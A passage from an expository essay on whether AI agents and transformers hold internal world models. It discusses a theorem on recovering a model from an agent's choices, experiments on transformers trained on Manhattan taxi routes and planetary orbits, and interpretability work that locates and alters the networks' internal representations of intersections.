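The result doesn't apply to simple controllers. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, nobody can extract the probabilities from its choices, however good those choices are. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. This fits the governor and the thermostat, which correct the current error. In both this result and Wentworth's, a model is necessary because the agent must cope with a wide range of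 tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observable worlds and to cases that involve chance.

The theorem shows that an agent's choices determine a model, and the proof gives a procedure for working it out, but the word "contain" suggests more than this. The procedure would extract an excellent model even from a table, like Block's conversation machine, that lists the right action for every goal and every history, although a system using the table would only look up actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that an agent uses the model, for example to plan. They have shown that whoever trains a general agent has to get this information into it somehow. The information might be there only in the way that distances are in a list of coordinates, from which someone else could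 calculate them.

The beliefs attributed to the coin counter could be entirely wrong, whereas this method recovers the probabilities in the agent's actual surroundings, because the agent couldn't otherwise succeed at so many tasks. So the observer isn't free to invent the model, even though it comes from behaviour.

### An impossible map of New York

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, also reconstructed a model from behaviour, but the model they reconstructed was inaccurate. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on routes for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given the start, the destination and the turns so far, a network had to predict the next turn. The routes followed a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from slightly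 varied ones, and some from random walks.

The networks almost always predicted turns that were possible, and they usually found the shortest route. But Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting possible turns is too easy a test. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

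Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, while routes that end at different intersections should differ in at least one. The networks did badly on these tests. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the networks' routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also failed when detours forced them off their routes.

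In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best fitted its answers was not Newton's and varied from one set of solar systems to another. This evidence was again behavioural, since it showed what the network could do after more training, not what it had represented.

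A network with a good map might still take an impossible turn because it has lost track of its position or can't plan far enough ahead. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) reran the taxi test with deeper networks, which did much better. They also chose journeys that required no more planning ahead than the training routes had, so that errors were more likely to reflect a faulty map.

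Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on a taxi's random wanderings and found a direction in its activity for each intersection. Using these directions, they could tell where the taxi was at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

To check that the network used this information, they changed the network's activity without changing the taxi's route. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the activity for that intersection with the activity for another, from which a different turn led to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that was right for the other intersection. It never chose that turn without the change, and it chose it only 8% of the time when they used the activity for a random intersection.

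They also looked for streets by activating an intersection, giving the network a turn, and measuring which intersection's activity grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. A separate direction in the network's activity worked like a compass pointing towards the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

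Richens and colleagues had warned that when researchers train a probe on the right answers, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. The moved-taxi experiment largely resolves this worry, because the network itself produced the new turn.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes errors because it misidentifies its current intersection. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in far fewer dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. When a long journey is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. The network then outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Anyone who reconstructs a map from the network's routes will draw this mistake as a street. Many confusions don't cause illegal turns, because intersections with the same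 legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout each journey. The share of long journeys without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on journeys with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour journeys still failed, so a weak signal may not be the whole explanation.

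The network fits Ismael's description of a system that steers by a map, except that it sometimes can't locate its own position on the map. Vafa and colleagues had inferred from bad routes that the map was bad, but for this network that inference was mistaken.

They may have been right about the other networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections in a network trained on the shortest routes, and at 17.1% in one trained on slightly varied routes. Both networks kept track of direction but had a much poorer internal map, and they failed almost every journey with forced detours. Tracking direction and having some knowledge of which turns were possible had been enough for ordinary journeys like those in their training.
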